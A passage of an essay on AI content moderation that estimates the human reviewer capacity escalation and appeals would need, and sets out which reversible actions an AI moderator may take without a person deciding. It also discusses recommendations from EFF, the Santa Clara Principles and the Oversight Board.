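The community should own that test set. If the company that supplies the model also chooses the test, it can choose cases that its model handles well. Wikibench showed that volunteers on Wikipedia can build such a set during their normal work. A forum should keep some cases secret so that developers can't train a model on them, add new cases as people's tactics change, and record individual votes so that disagreements stay visible. A small forum may not have enough cases or volunteers to do this alone, but it could share the work with similar forums and label the shared cases by its own standard.

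### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an AI moderator makes a million decisions a day and escalates 2% of them to human reviewers. At three minutes each, those 20,000 cases take 1,000 hours a day to review. If each reviewer can spend six hours of a shift on cases, the platform needs about 167 reviewers each day. Having a panel of three review every case would take 3,000 hours and 500 reviewers.

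| Arrangement | Reviewer-hours a day |
|---|---|
| 2% escalated, one reviewer, three minutes | 1,000 |
| The same, with three reviewers for a third of the cases | 1,667 |
| The same, with two reviewers for every case and a third if they disagree 48% of the time | 2,480 |
| The same, with three reviewers for every case | 3,000 |
| 5% escalated, one reviewer, three minutes | 2,500 |
| 2% escalated, one reviewer, 15 minutes | 5,000 |

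The 48% comes from the earlier example of 1,000 threads as doubtful as Colin's. Most escalated cases would divide reviewers less, so the actual figure for that arrangement would probably be lower.

The weakest assumption is that each review takes three minutes. A reviewer may be able to read the cycle-lane thread in that time, but not also check Colin's history, open the council's report and record a reason. One careful review of 15 minutes takes more time than three hurried ones, but it is probably the better choice for a case that depends on a missing fact. Three reviewers make more sense when everybody knows the facts but disagrees about the standard.

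Escalation doesn't catch errors in the 980,000 decisions that the AI makes alone. If 1% of those are wrong, the AI makes 9,800 mistakes a day that no reviewer sees. Auditing 1,000 random decisions with two reviewers each would take 100 hours, a tenth of the basic reviewing time for escalation. A platform that cuts its staff should be very reluctant to cut its audits, because without them it couldn't tell what effect the other cuts had.

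A small forum could easily escalate ten times as large a share of its decisions as the platform does. If it makes 200 decisions a day and escalates 20% of them, one volunteer can review all 40 in two hours. The difficulty is finding a volunteer who is awake when Ines needs help.

### What an AI may do alone

Human review takes time, and much of the harm from the delay falls on the target. If someone posts a question to Ines every half hour and a decision takes 12 hours, she could receive 24 more messages before anyone acts. She would have to deal with them herself if the AI moderator needed approval for every action. Letting it suspend people immediately would protect her but harm anyone it misjudged.

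Temporary, narrow measures avoid much of this conflict. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the decisions in cases of suspected bad faith.

| Action | What a sincere person loses | Should the AI act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what would answer the question | A minute or two | Yes |
| Stop replies to one person for 24 hours | The chance to ask that person today | Yes, if the limit ends automatically |
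| Hide one message | A place in a conversation that may soon be over | Only if it can quote the conduct that broke a rule |
| Suspend the account | The ability to speak to anyone on the forum | No |
| Ban the account permanently | Contacts, reputation and perhaps income | No |

A sincere person can answer a clarifying question with little effort, and the answer may resolve a misunderstanding, although it doesn't prove that anyone is sincere. Limiting his replies to Ines would protect her whatever his motive, and he could still ask other people about the road.

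Reversible steps can still do harm. If a message is restored after three days, the conversation has already moved on, and a reply limit on the last day of a public consultation could take away Colin's only chance to ask his question. Ten one-day limits in a fortnight could also have much the same effect as a suspension, so the forum should cap how many an AI can impose before a person must examine the case.

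If temporary limits expire automatically, they won't become permanent just because nobody has time to review them. But on an understaffed forum, this means someone can return to Ines every morning. Letting her block him would help, since a block requires no judgment about his motives. Blocking wouldn't help if ten people took turns, so the AI might also limit how many new accounts can reply to her in an hour. The AI could do this without accusing anyone of bad faith, though it would delay some sincere newcomers.

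A credible threat or a hacked account may justify immediate suspension, because waiting could cause serious harm. Suspected sealioning is rarely that urgent, so the AI can stop the contact first and a person can decide about the account later.

### Recommendations from outside the companies

In July 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published eight recommendations on automated moderation. It said companies should use automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, disclose when they use it, and have people decide appeals promptly. It also said they should regularly audit their systems for bias and their suppliers for compliance with the same principles, and publish assessments of how moderation affects human rights. Lawmakers, it said, should not require automated moderation or dictate technical choices that favour particular views.

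EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, which allow companies to use automation to identify or remove content or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the automation's accuracy. A company could hardly meet this condition for sealioning, because people so often disagree about whether someone is doing it. A temporary reply limit is easier to defend because it doesn't remove content or suspend accounts.

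Cost is the most direct obstacle to the recommendation that people decide appeals, but it may be smaller than it sounds. Platforms received 165 million appeals in the EU over two years, or about 226,000 a day. At three minutes each, these would take 11,300 hours a day, which would require about 1,900 reviewers on duty across all the platforms. The largest companies could afford their share even if difficult appeals took several times as long, but smaller platforms might struggle.

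EFF acknowledges that automation can spare moderators from seeing horrific material. That is a strong reason to automate decisions about violent videos, and a much weaker one for threads like Colin's, which are tedious but seldom traumatic.

Its call for bias audits conflicts with privacy. To check whether an AI wrongly accuses second-language writers or a religious minority of bad faith, an auditor needs to know who belongs to those groups. A forum can recruit volunteers or test the AI on invented threads, which avoids collecting everyone's details but may miss what happens in real disputes. Audits by language are easier, and they can reveal failures that a good global average could hide. EFF cites documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which showed that Meta's older software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time.

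ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers* considers language models most promising for sorting complex cases, explaining decisions, speeding up appeals and finding systematic errors, and most dangerous as blunt tools for removing posts. Using AI to speed up appeals is compatible with EFF's position if the AI gathers the evidence and a person decides the appeal, but not if a model makes the decision.

The Oversight Board is examining many of the same questions. In March, its co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits of Meta's plan but asked for independent oversight, regular audits and publication of the test results (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). On 1 October, the Board opened an inquiry into the use of language models in moderation (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). It asked for public comments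 on how these systems compare with human reviewers and older software, when they should escalate cases, how to test and audit them, and how to handle appeals. The inquiry will lead to guidance for the whole industry, but the Board has not yet published its report.

The Board will need to examine both missed violations and wrongful removals. In one response, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, warned that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make hateful posts seem harmless. Its example is a juice-box emoji that stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. EFF is more concerned about wrongful removals, particularly of posts by marginalised people. A company could satisfy either group by making its system stricter or more lenient, and only figures for both kinds of error would show whether reducing one had increased the other.

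Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to the new system, an advantage over most outsiders. Confidentiality protects users' posts and makes it harder for people to evade the rules, but it also means the public will have to trust conclusions it can't check, from a body that Meta created and funded. The Board could reduce this problem by publishing error rates for each policy and language, along with how often human labellers disagreed, while keeping the posts and the model's instructions private.
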